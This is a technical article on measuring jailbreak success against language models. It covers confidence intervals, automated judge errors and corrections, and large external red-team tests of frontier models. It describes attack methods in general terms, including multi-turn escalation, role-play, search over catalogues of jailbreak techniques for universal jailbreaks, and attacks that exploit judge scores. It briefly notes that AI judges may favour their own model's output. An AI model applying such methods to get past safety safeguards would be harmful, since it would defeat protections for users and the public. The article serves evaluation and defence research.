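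Their test shows that the assumed distribution can be wrong, but it doesn't directly refute Feng and colleagues, who estimate the parameters by a different method and start the projection from the measured rate, so the projection always matches that rate at its starting point. A tester can check the assumed distribution by using the first 50 attempts to predict the result after 100, then comparing the prediction with the actual result. Passing that check supports a modest extrapolation, but not one to a million attempts.

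The confidence interval that Feng and colleagues propose covers only the uncertainty in $\alpha$ and treats the starting rate as exact. But a rate of 60% on 159 independent prompts, used as an estimate for a wider population of requests, has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either side before any extrapolation.

### Confidence intervals for "at least one success"

When testers have recorded many attempts on each prompt, resampling both the prompts and the attempts can produce confidence intervals that usually miss the true success rate. Zhang and colleagues used this method, then checked it in a simulation with 100 prompts, 100 attempts per prompt and a 1% chance of success on each attempt. The true success rate within 100 attempts was 63.4%, but their nominal 95% interval contained it in only 4% of the simulated datasets.

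The error comes from resampling the attempts. A prompt with one success in 100 attempts has a 37% chance of losing that success when the program draws 100 attempts from the originals with replacement, while a prompt with no successes can't gain one. The resampled datasets therefore contain too few broken prompts, averaging about 47% in this example, which shifts the whole interval down. The lower end never exceeded the true rate in the simulation, so Zhang and colleagues use it only as a cautious lower bound. The upper end may be too low, which could falsely reassure a developer.

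If the budget equals the number of recorded attempts, a much simpler interval works. Each prompt gives one yes/no result, so the tester can apply the Wilson formula to the number of prompts broken. If 63 of 100 independent prompts are broken, the interval runs from 53% to 72%. For a smaller budget, the tester can estimate each prompt's chance of being broken from its counts and then resample whole prompts, without redrawing their attempts.

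Resampling prompts gives inaccurate confidence intervals when very few of them succeed or fail. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that an ordinary bootstrap interval for a simple proportion was as inaccurate as the textbook normal interval. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling made the bootstrap interval considerably more accurate.

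The tester has to resample the larger units as well as the repeated runs, as with attack prompts that share a base prompt. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of AI agents that operate computers, where most tasks either always succeeded or always failed. Resampling only the repeated runs gave intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Also resampling the task configurations raised this to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%.

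Even a correct interval may be wide for a well-defended system. Zhang and colleagues repeated one test on Gemma 2 9B with a new random seed and on different hardware. The success rate per attempt fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of prompts broken within 100 attempts fell from 15 to 8. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, chance strongly affects how many different prompts those successes are spread across.

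## Errors made by automated judges

If all 10,000 attacks in a test failed but the automated judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 500, the test would still record 20 successes.

Testers use automated judges mainly because there are too many responses for people to read. A full run of the MLCommons benchmark would produce 23,232 responses, which would take one person about 387 hours to read at a minute each. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which reviews about 90 jailbreak papers, mentions a team that paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. At that rate, reading every response once would cost more than $10,000.

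### Four kinds of judge

The cheapest judge is a program that searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Its verdicts are easy to explain. Ran and colleagues found that phrase matching was the second most common judging method in papers released between May 2023 and April 2024, partly because researchers wanted to compare their results with those of well-known earlier attacks.

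Phrase matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, which produces both false successes and false refusals. One well-known list left out "not legal" and "not ethical", so a refusal in those words could count as a success. Incoherent answers also count as successes, which is how this method produced a success rate of 100% in an experiment where an AI judge found 50%. But a response that opens with an apology and then gives full instructions counts as a refusal.

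Trained classifiers learn from examples labelled by people. Some are moderation services built by companies to detect offensive or dangerous text. These services usually assess only the text, without checking whether it answers the original request, so they can miss a successful jailbreak written in calm, technical language. Other classifiers learn from labelled jailbreak responses. They take little compute to run, but Ran and colleagues warn that their accuracy depends heavily on the training examples and may not extend to other kinds of response.

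A third option is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions that determine what counts as a success. Ran and colleagues collected examples in which the model must judge whether the response answers the question instead of refusing, judge only whether the text is harmful, or give a score from 1 to 10 that reflects detail and accuracy. The same response could therefore get three different verdicts. If the judge is a commercial model, its developer may also update it between two tests.

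A detailed rubric makes the criterion more explicit. The MLCommons judge first checks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then gives separate scores from 0 to 2 for legitimisation (how far the response treats the harmful act as acceptable) and enablement (how much practical help it gives). For most hazard categories, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. A response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it would count as a violation because it would score 2 for enablement, despite scoring 0 for legitimisation.

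Testers can also take a majority vote of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Automated judges appear to share many of their mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with human labels on a difficult set of responses. Three judges had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, but their accuracies fell to between 17% and 30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong. On several base prompts, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

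### From errors to a biased success rate

The true-positive rate (TPR) of a yes/no judge is the share of truly successful attacks that it counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. A perfect judge has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%.

Suppose the true success rate is $\alpha$. The judge correctly flags a fraction TPR of the successful attacks, which contributes $\text{TPR}\times\alpha$ to the measured rate. It also flags a fraction FPR of the failed ones, which contributes $\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$. The expected attack success rate is therefore

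$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

Solving for $\alpha$ gives a correction:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It works only if the TPR is higher than the FPR, and it becomes unstable when the two are close because the denominator is near zero.

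When successful attacks are rare, a judge's false positives affect the measured attack success rate (ASR) far more than its misses do. If the true rate is 3%, each percentage point added to the false positive rate (FPR) raises the expected ASR by 0.97 points, while each point lost from the true positive rate (TPR) lowers it by only 0.03. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the expected ASR is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above, so well-protected systems will tend to look less safe than they are.

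Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the success rate appears to be 46% for system A and 60% for system B. The table shows verdicts on 100 responses per system that would produce these figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truly successful attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Successful attacks that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
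| Failed attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Failed attacks that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong verdicts | 20 | 20 |
| **Reported ASR** | **46%** | **60%** |

The judge detects 76% of successful jailbreaks on system A and 90% on system B (its true positive rate, or TPR). It also wrongly counts 16% of failed attempts on A and 30% on B as successes (its false positive rate, or FPR). Correcting each system's measured success rate with the judge's error rates on that system gives 50% for both. Readers can't make this correction if a report gives only the judge's accuracy.

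### When more prompts don't help

Suppose a judge flags 250 responses in a test of 5,000 independent prompts, giving an ASR of 5%. The sampling margin is about ±0.6 percentage points, which looks precise.

The tester knows from earlier work that the judge's TPR is 90%. To estimate the FPR, people read 200 safe responses and find that the judge wrongly flagged four of them, or 2%. The corrected rate is

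$$\frac{0.05-0.02}{0.90-0.02}=3.4\%.$$

Four errors in 200 give an uncertain estimate of the false positive rate (FPR), with a 95% Wilson interval from about 0.8% to 5.0%. The corrected success rate is 4.7% with an FPR of 0.8% and zero with an FPR of 5.0%, so the tester can't rule out that every success was a false alarm.

Testing 50,000 prompts rather than 5,000 would reduce the sampling margin to about 0.2 points, but uncertainty in the judge's false positive rate would still allow a corrected rate anywhere from 0% to 4.7%. If people instead checked 2,000 safe responses and found 40 judge errors, that range would narrow to between about 2.6% and 4.0%.

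Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance that includes all three sources of uncertainty. For a jailbreak test, it is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\alpha)\approx\frac{\dfrac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n}+\dfrac{(1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\dfrac{\hat\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

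Here $n$ is the number of responses the judge assessed in the test. People checked $m_0$ safe responses to estimate the FPR and $m_1$ harmful ones to estimate the TPR. If the TPR in the example also came from 200 labels, uncertainty in the FPR would account for about 90% of the total variance and the choice of test prompts for about 9%.

The formula also shows which responses people should label. In this example, the variance is lowest when they check about 13 safe responses for every harmful one. An approximate rule from Lee and colleagues gives eight or nine. Testers can't follow these ratios exactly, because they don't know whether a response is safe until someone has read it, but the rule helps them decide when to stop looking for more harmful responses.

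For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group before calculating the interval. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels. The corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

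### MLCommons' 859 labelled responses

MLCommons checked its judge against human labels for 859 responses, which came from 15 base prompts, ten attacks and twelve systems. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.54 for legitimisation and 0.63 for enablement, the two scores behind the verdict. Different pairs of scores can lead to the same verdict, so reviewers can agree on the verdict while disagreeing on a score. After this check, a single reviewer labelled each remaining response.

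Maple and colleagues report that the judge missed 16.4% of the violating responses (a TPR of 83.6%) and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the non-violating ones (the FPR). They chose this judge because it had the best balance of errors among the candidates, and they had tuned it to miss few harmful responses. That tuning is sensible for a filter that screens dangerous content, but it produces many false positives in a test where most responses are safe.

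These error rates can't be right for the benchmark itself. The expected ASR is a weighted average of the TPR and the FPR, so it must lie between them. With these rates, the judge should have flagged at least 37.9% of the responses even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without attacks. The correction formula therefore gives an impossible true rate of about −42% under attack.

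The false positive rates (FPRs) most likely differed because the two sets contained different mixes of safe responses. An FPR is an average over many kinds of safe response, and some are much harder to judge than others. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of plain refusals and 50% of harmless vague or partial answers. If the safe responses in a validation set are three quarters vague or partial answers and one quarter plain refusals, the judge's FPR is about 38%. If the benchmark has the reverse proportions, the FPR is about 13%.

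The two sets also had different base prompts, and the validation set covered a wider group of systems and lacked two attacks that MLCommons added later. MLCommons used the labelled responses to choose the judge. If it calculated the error rates from those same responses, the rates are probably a little too low for new responses of the same kind, which makes the mismatch harder to explain by chance.

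The 859 labels also carry less information than 859 independent labels would, because they come from only 15 base prompts. If judge errors on the same base prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the labels would be equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

Without the judge's error rates on the benchmark itself, the benchmark results are consistent with a wide range of true success rates. If the TPR of 83.6% carried over, a measured rate of 18.65% could mean that 22% of attacks succeeded and the judge raised no false alarms, or that none succeeded and the judge wrongly flagged 18.65% of the responses. The true rate is presumably between 0% and 22%, but the published figures don't narrow that range.

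The resilience gap would be more reliable than either rate if the judge made the same errors with and without attacks. But attacks often produce stories, code or other unusual formats that are harder to judge. If the true unsafe rate were 8% in both conditions, the TPR were 83.6%, and the FPR were 5% for responses to plain requests and 12% for responses to attack prompts, the measured rates would be 11.3% and 17.7%. The resilience gap would be 6.4 points, close to the published 7.57, even though the attacks had no effect.

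MLCommons' grades have a similar weakness. It grades most systems by dividing their unsafe rate by that of a reference system, and expects this to cancel part of the judge's error. Division cancels an error that multiplies every rate by the same factor, but false alarms add roughly the same amount to every rate. If two systems have true unsafe rates of 2% and 4%, their measured rates would be 11.5% and 12.9% with a judge that has a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 10%. The second system is twice as unsafe as the first but appears only 13% worse. On the MLCommons scale, with the first system as the reference, this error would raise the second system's grade from Fair to Good.

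Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may not cancel out and advise readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise. They plan to use a new judge and a larger set of labels, with a procedure for settling disagreements. Because they published both error rates with clear definitions, outsiders can discover the mismatch, which they could not do from a single accuracy figure.

### Errors that differ by system and attack

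Automated judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an older model, for compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake on other models. Another study found that AI judges can favour their own model's output.

A judge's error rate also depends on the attack. Some attacks cause the target system to produce nonsense or invented details, which a judge may count as harmful. Such an attack can have a high ASR because it causes judge errors more often than it bypasses the safeguards.

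*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the most direct evidence. It tested four open-weight models with five methods of eliciting harmful responses, including plain requests. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The paper then compared the automated judges' verdicts with these ratings. On plain requests, one judge was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for a larger Gemma model.

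Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful would not have solved the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers calculated how often another judge gave a higher score to a random harmful response than to a random harmless one. The result ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, while guessing would achieve 50%. The lowest figure was for an attack that uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts, which may favour prompts that raise the score over prompts that get harmful answers.

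An attack that makes many attempts can benefit from judge errors even without such feedback. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per prompt and counted as successful if the judge flagged any response. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each prompt instead of stopping at the first.

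One study shows that automated judges are poor at separating real successes from false alarms among suspicious responses, which are the responses that an attack success rate (ASR) counts. Its conclusion that judges perform little better than a coin flip in adversarial tests is too broad, because people rated only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This removed most of the clear refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge and the most common in many tests. For example, a judge that is right on 99% of 900 clear refusals and 55% of 100 doubtful responses has an overall accuracy of 94.6%.

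Some of the disagreement may also come from different criteria. The human raters counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions would not work. A judge that requires usable detail would not count some of those responses as harmful, which is not necessarily an error by its own standard.

### Choosing which responses people check

Human reviewers found that only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses the judge flagged (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) This share is the judge's precision. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by this precision.

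That correction removes false alarms but leaves out the successes the judge missed. In the example with 5,000 prompts, an FPR of 2% and a true rate of 3.4%, about 170 responses are harmful. The judge flags 153 of them, along with 97 safe ones, so its precision is 61%. Multiplying the ASR of 5% by 61% gives 3.1% instead of the true 3.4%, because the other 17 harmful responses are among the 4,750 that the judge passed.

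Precision also changes with the true success rate, even with the same judge. If attacks succeeded ten times as often in this example, precision would rise from 61% to about 96%. A tester who uses the precision measured on a vulnerable model to correct the results for a safer one will therefore remove too few false alarms.

To measure both kinds of error, people need to read a random sample of the responses that the judge flagged and another random sample of those it passed. The true rate is then the sum of two parts:

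$$\alpha = F\times\text{precision}+(1-F)\times\text{miss share}.$$

Here $F$ is the share of all responses that the judge flagged, and the miss share is the proportion of responses it passed that are truly harmful. Because the labels come from the test itself, the tester doesn't have to assume that error rates measured elsewhere still apply.

A small sample of passed responses leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many successes the judge missed, although reading these responses is tedious and rarely turns up anything. In the example, a random 200 of the 4,750 passed responses would have about an even chance of containing no harmful ones. Even if the sample contained none, up to 1.5% of the passed responses could still be harmful. That would be about 71 missed successes, enough to add 1.4 percentage points to the success rate.

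Ghosh and colleagues describe a routine version of such checks in AILuminate, where people rate a small percentage of the responses to verify the panel of judges. For a comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system and attack. That takes many more labels, since eight systems and eleven attacks make 88 combinations, and even 50 labels for each would total 4,400. A tester could start with the largest differences in ASR, since readers are most likely to repeat those results.

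### Combining human and automated labels

People's labels are accurate but few, while automated verdicts are plentiful but biased. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for combining the two. A refined version called PPI++ estimates the true rate as

$$\hat\alpha = \bar{Y}+\lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}}-\hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}).$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the success rate that people found in the labelled sample, $\hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the judge's rate on that same sample, and $\hat{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's rate on the large test. The bracket shows whether the labelled sample happened to have a higher or lower rate of apparent successes than the large test. The weight $\lambda$, usually between 0 and 1, determines how much to adjust for this difference. The calculation sets it close to 0 if the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to people's.

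Suppose the judge assesses 5,000 responses and flags 5.0%. People label another 500 random responses from the same system under the same attacks and find 16 successes, or 3.2%. The judge flags 23 of the 500, or 4.6%. With $\lambda$ at about 0.55, the estimate is 3.2% + 0.55 × (5.0% − 4.6%) = 3.4%.

With the error rates from the earlier example, PPI++ gives a 95% margin of error of about ±1.1 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give about ±1.6 points, so adding the judge's verdicts improves precision almost as much as doubling the number of human labels. Using the same 500 labels to estimate the TPR and FPR for the correction formula would give about ±1.6 points, no better than the human labels alone.

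Unlike PPI++, the correction formula doesn't need a labelled sample with the same true success rate as the test. Suppose that the true rate in the test was 3.4%, but half of the responses that people had labelled were harmful. With $\lambda$ at 1, as in the original form of PPI, the expected PPI++ estimate would be 9%. The correction formula would still give 3.4%, provided that the judge's TPR and FPR were the same in both sets.

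Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula because, they argue, testers often collect human labels in advance and reuse them, and the same judge with the same instructions should behave the same way on new data. But the MLCommons results show that the same judge's error rates can change a great deal between two sets of responses.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of estimating a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. The study compared two open-weight models on questions with known answers from a benchmark of academic knowledge. On biology questions, one judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one biology comparison, reusing the error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

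Fiedler suggests checking that the difference between the judge's TPR and FPR is large, and similar for both systems, before trusting a corrected result. In simulations where this difference was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, reusing the error rates made the comparison less accurate than using the judge's uncorrected verdicts.

Fiedler notes that passing the second check is not enough. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the judge's true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.6 for both systems. But correcting system B's reported success rate of 60% with the judge's error rates on system A gives 73%, when the true rate is 50%. Testers should therefore also compare the two systems' TPRs and FPRs separately.

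Human labels alone sometimes give a more precise success rate than using the same number of labels to correct the judge's results. Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction formula is more precise. If half of the attacks succeed, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and safe responses must be at least 85% accurate, even if it can assess an unlimited number of responses. If only 5% succeed, it must be about 96% accurate.

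None of the seven AI judges tested on one set of human preferences met the condition, though a judge did on an easier set. Those judges were choosing the better of two chatbot answers, so the results don't show how many would meet it when judging jailbreak responses. PPI++ avoids most of this problem by giving a poor judge little weight, but it still depends on the labelled sample. For a severe hazard with a true success rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 500 labelled responses would contain 2.5 successes on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none.

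## Large tests of current models by outside groups

Three organisations that do not build frontier models published large jailbreak tests of them in 2026. Cisco, a US networking and security company, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The nonprofit FAR.AI counted attacks that work on most requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. The startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

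### Cisco's two tests of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the single-turn test, each model received the same 2,006 attack prompts, one message at a time, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

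The single-turn success rate is the share of prompts that succeeded, while the multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, with an average of about 4.8 attacks per conversation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the multi-turn rate was 11.16%. If every conversation had 4.8 attacks, the share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from 11%, if every attack in those conversations succeeded, to 54%, if no conversation had more than one success. A buyer who wants to know how often a persistent user gets through needs this share, and can't work it out from the per-attack rate alone.

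The table shows nine of the models. The 95% margins come from the normal approximation, which Conley and Chang also used. The calculation uses 2,006 prompts per model for the first test and the average of about 466 attacks per model for the second.

| Model | Single-turn ASR (%) | Multi-turn ASR (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 ± 2.1 | 88.30 ± 2.9 | +54.15 |
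| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 ± 1.7 | 73.35 ± 4.0 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 ± 1.9 | 43.47 ± 4.5 | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 ± 2.1 | 30.85 ± 4.2 | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 ± 2.1 | 28.87 ± 4.1 | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 ± 0.7 | 24.68 ± 3.9 | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 ± 0.9 | 23.50 ± 3.8 | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 ± 0.6 | 11.16 ± 2.9 | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 ± 2.1 | 7.89 ± 2.4 | −26.16 |

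The multi-turn margins are probably too narrow, because attacks in the same conversation are related. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the margin for Gemini 3 Pro would be about ±5.9 points instead of ±4.0. If all the attacks in a conversation had the same result, it would be ±8.8 points.

### Why the rankings changed

Even the widest of these margins can't explain the largest changes in rank. Attacks succeeded three and a half times as often on Amazon's Nova Lite as on Gemini 3 Pro in the single-turn test, but two and a half times as often on Gemini in the multi-turn test. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn rate of the 15 models and the lowest multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 was within 0.6 points of the lowest single-turn rate but had the sixth-highest multi-turn rate.

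Smaller differences are less certain. Nova 2 Lite leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 3.3 points in the multi-turn test, but the interval runs from about −0.5 to 7.0 points even if all the attacks were independent.

The last column of the table reflects more than the effect of letting the attacker continue. An attacker with several turns could open with the single-turn prompt and stop if it worked, so extra turns alone can't make a model harder to break. The falls of 26 to 35 points for the Nova models must come from other differences between the tests, such as the attacks, the requests or the unit of counting. Conley and Chang chose the single-turn prompts partly for their high success rates, while the multi-turn attacks followed five broad strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation.

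The same differences could explain part of Gemini's rise. The results support Conley and Chang's claim that a single-turn rate is a poor guide to a multi-turn one, but they don't show that persistence added 55 points. To isolate that effect, a tester would have to use the same base prompts in both tests and calculate both success rates per base prompt.

The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast better isolates the effect of reasoning mode, because the model and the tests were the same. The multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% with reasoning switched on. A report that names the model but not this setting could therefore be wrong by about 45 percentage points.

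Success rates varied far more between models than between strategies. The five strategies' average success rates across the models ranged from 20.04% to 29.89%, but within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

The study provides much less evidence about individual kinds of harm. Most combinations of model and category had only five multi-turn attacks, and if all five failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. Conley and Chang warn readers not to treat the results for individual categories as stable.

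They also took the verdicts from existing records without rechecking them and report no error rates for the judging. Judges can make more mistakes on one model than on another, but this could hardly account for the 80-point gap between the highest and lowest multi-turn rates.

Cisco sells a security product, AI Defense, and says that findings like these inform it. It argues that companies need protection outside the model because no model is safe under repeated attack, so it benefits if readers conclude that models are vulnerable. This is a reason for caution about the overall level of the rates, but it wouldn't explain why Nova 2 Lite did better than Gemini.

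### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built their attacks from a catalogue of 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. In the random search, the researchers drew 1,000 combinations. In the guided search, one experienced red teamer put together 500, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice. Both searches spread their attacks roughly evenly over the catalogue's 23 core strategies, the techniques that carry the harmful request.

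The 360 base prompts, which the paper calls attacker goals, include 72 for each of five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. Half are technically specific requests that outside experts reviewed, and the other half state a harmful purpose plainly.

Timm and colleagues also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without an attack. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. When an attack succeeds on these requests, that is therefore good evidence that it defeated a safeguard, which was not true for many of the questions Chu and colleagues wrote.

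Running all 1,500 attacks on every request for four models would have taken 2.16 million attack prompts. The researchers reduced this with three stages, applied separately to each domain:

1. They tried every attack on 8 requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 4.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests and called an attack universal if it succeeded on three quarters of them.

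The first stage took 240,000 attack prompts. It would rarely discard a good attack by chance, since one that the judge passes 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8 requests. (The paper gives the final threshold both as "greater than" and as "at least" 75%, which matters only for an attack that succeeds on exactly 54 requests.)

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 guided | Total | Cost of finding one by random search |
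|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. Many of the successful attacks share techniques, so the 448 universal jailbreaks reflect fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, and a developer might stop dozens of them with one fix.

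FAR.AI also works with the companies it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it tests models for developers before release. Gleave leads FAR.AI and is an author of the leaderboard paper.

### What zero in 1,000 rules out

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 independent random draws gives a 95% upper bound of 0.30% by the zero-success formula. This bounds the share of combinations in FAR.AI's catalogue that would pass its universality test, with each combination weighted by its chance of being drawn. For Gemini, finding 18 in 1,000 draws gives a Wilson interval from 1.1% to 2.8%. The random search is therefore enough to show that universal jailbreaks from this catalogue are rarer on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than on Gemini.

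This result does not rule out universal jailbreaks. If all 100 million combinations were equally likely to be drawn, the upper bound of 0.30% would amount to 300,000 of them. The bound is looser for any one part of the catalogue. Each core strategy had about 43 random attacks, and zero successes in 43 is compatible with a success rate of up to 6.7%.

The same formula would give a bound of 0.60% for the 500 guided attacks, but that bound would not apply to any definable population, because the red teamer chose the combinations by judgement, with no known selection probabilities. The attacks also reflect one person's experience, so all 500 may share any blind spot that person has, and having the same person write 5,000 would not fix this.

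The guided search is still informative as a campaign, even though its two zeros can't be turned into a percentage. Kaur judges a failed campaign by whether the same effort would have broken a weaker system. Here, the same effort produced 385 universal jailbreaks on one model and 231 on another, which makes the two zeros more impressive than they would be alone.

Both searches left out attacks that adapt to the target system's responses, because these are expensive to run on thousands of combinations. A bound from the catalogue does not apply to these attacks, which Timm and colleagues expect to be more effective against the best-protected models.

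### A strict judge and a high threshold

The automated judge scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an attack counted as successful only if the response passed all three checks. When the researchers compared the judge's results with human labels on 600 responses, they found that it had marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

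Missing successes is a serious problem when an attack has to reach 75% to count as universal. With those error rates, an attack that truly worked on 80% of requests would have a measured rate of about 62%. To reach a measured rate of 75% on average, it would need a true rate of about 98%.

The judge missed a third of the successes on biological requests. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67% on average. Neither search found a universal biological jailbreak on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the judge may be part of the reason. The judge can't have missed a third of the successes for every attack, because it found ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Strong filters are another plausible explanation. When the researchers sent the biological requests without an attack, the companies' systems blocked more than 80% of them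 before either model could respond.

Timm and colleagues say that the errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the judge's miss rates were similar on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The miss rate for the strongest models is unknown. The labelled sample contained 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after review people found no successful jailbreaks among them, so the judge's miss rate on them couldn't be measured. The sample contained no responses from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher miss rate on those two models could hide some universal jailbreaks, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 448 to zero.

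The judge also didn't check whether the answers were correct. The counts measure how often safeguards fail, but a universal jailbreak may still produce instructions that don't work.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's cost measure describes an attacker who already has its software and tries combinations in random order. The attacker tests each one on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on up to 103 requests to confirm that it is universal. The expected cost is

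$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\left[8+\bar{s}\,(103-8)\right]\times\frac{N}{\sum_v w_v}\times R.$$

The average price of one attempt is $\bar{c}$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average chance that a combination passes the first test, so the first part is the average cost of trying one combination. The pool contains $N$ combinations, and $w_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both tests, so the fraction is the number of combinations the attacker can expect to try before finding one that works. The factor $R$ raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas.

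The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumptions. The estimate for Grok 4.5 in the typical domain rises from $164 to $925 if the attacker skips the cheap first test. FAR.AI's launch page, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok's weakest domain, while the lowest figure for a domain in the paper's main cost table is $102. The order of the models is more stable. Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest at every setting the researchers tried.

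When Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they replaced the sum in the formula with 3, the largest number of successes reasonably compatible with seeing none. The result is a lower bound on the average cost. They describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, which is too strong, because some attackers would succeed early by luck. If 0.30% of combinations worked, attackers would need about 333 tries on average, but half of them would succeed within about 230.

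The $14,200 is also the same for both models, in all five domains, and with or without the first test. Identical figures are hard to explain, because the formula uses each model's own price per attempt and the first test should make the search much cheaper. The amount is safer to read as a common ceiling on what the test could measure than as an estimate for either model. The claim of a hundredfold gap in cost between Grok and the strongest models relies on this figure. The counts of 63 and zero in 1,000 are better evidence of the difference because they don't depend on it.

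### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker covers newer systems than the other two studies. According to iAfrica, it found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Two systems can have the same jailbreak success rate on one attempt but very different rates after many. Readers therefore need success rates for several numbers of attempts to judge the risk from a persistent user.

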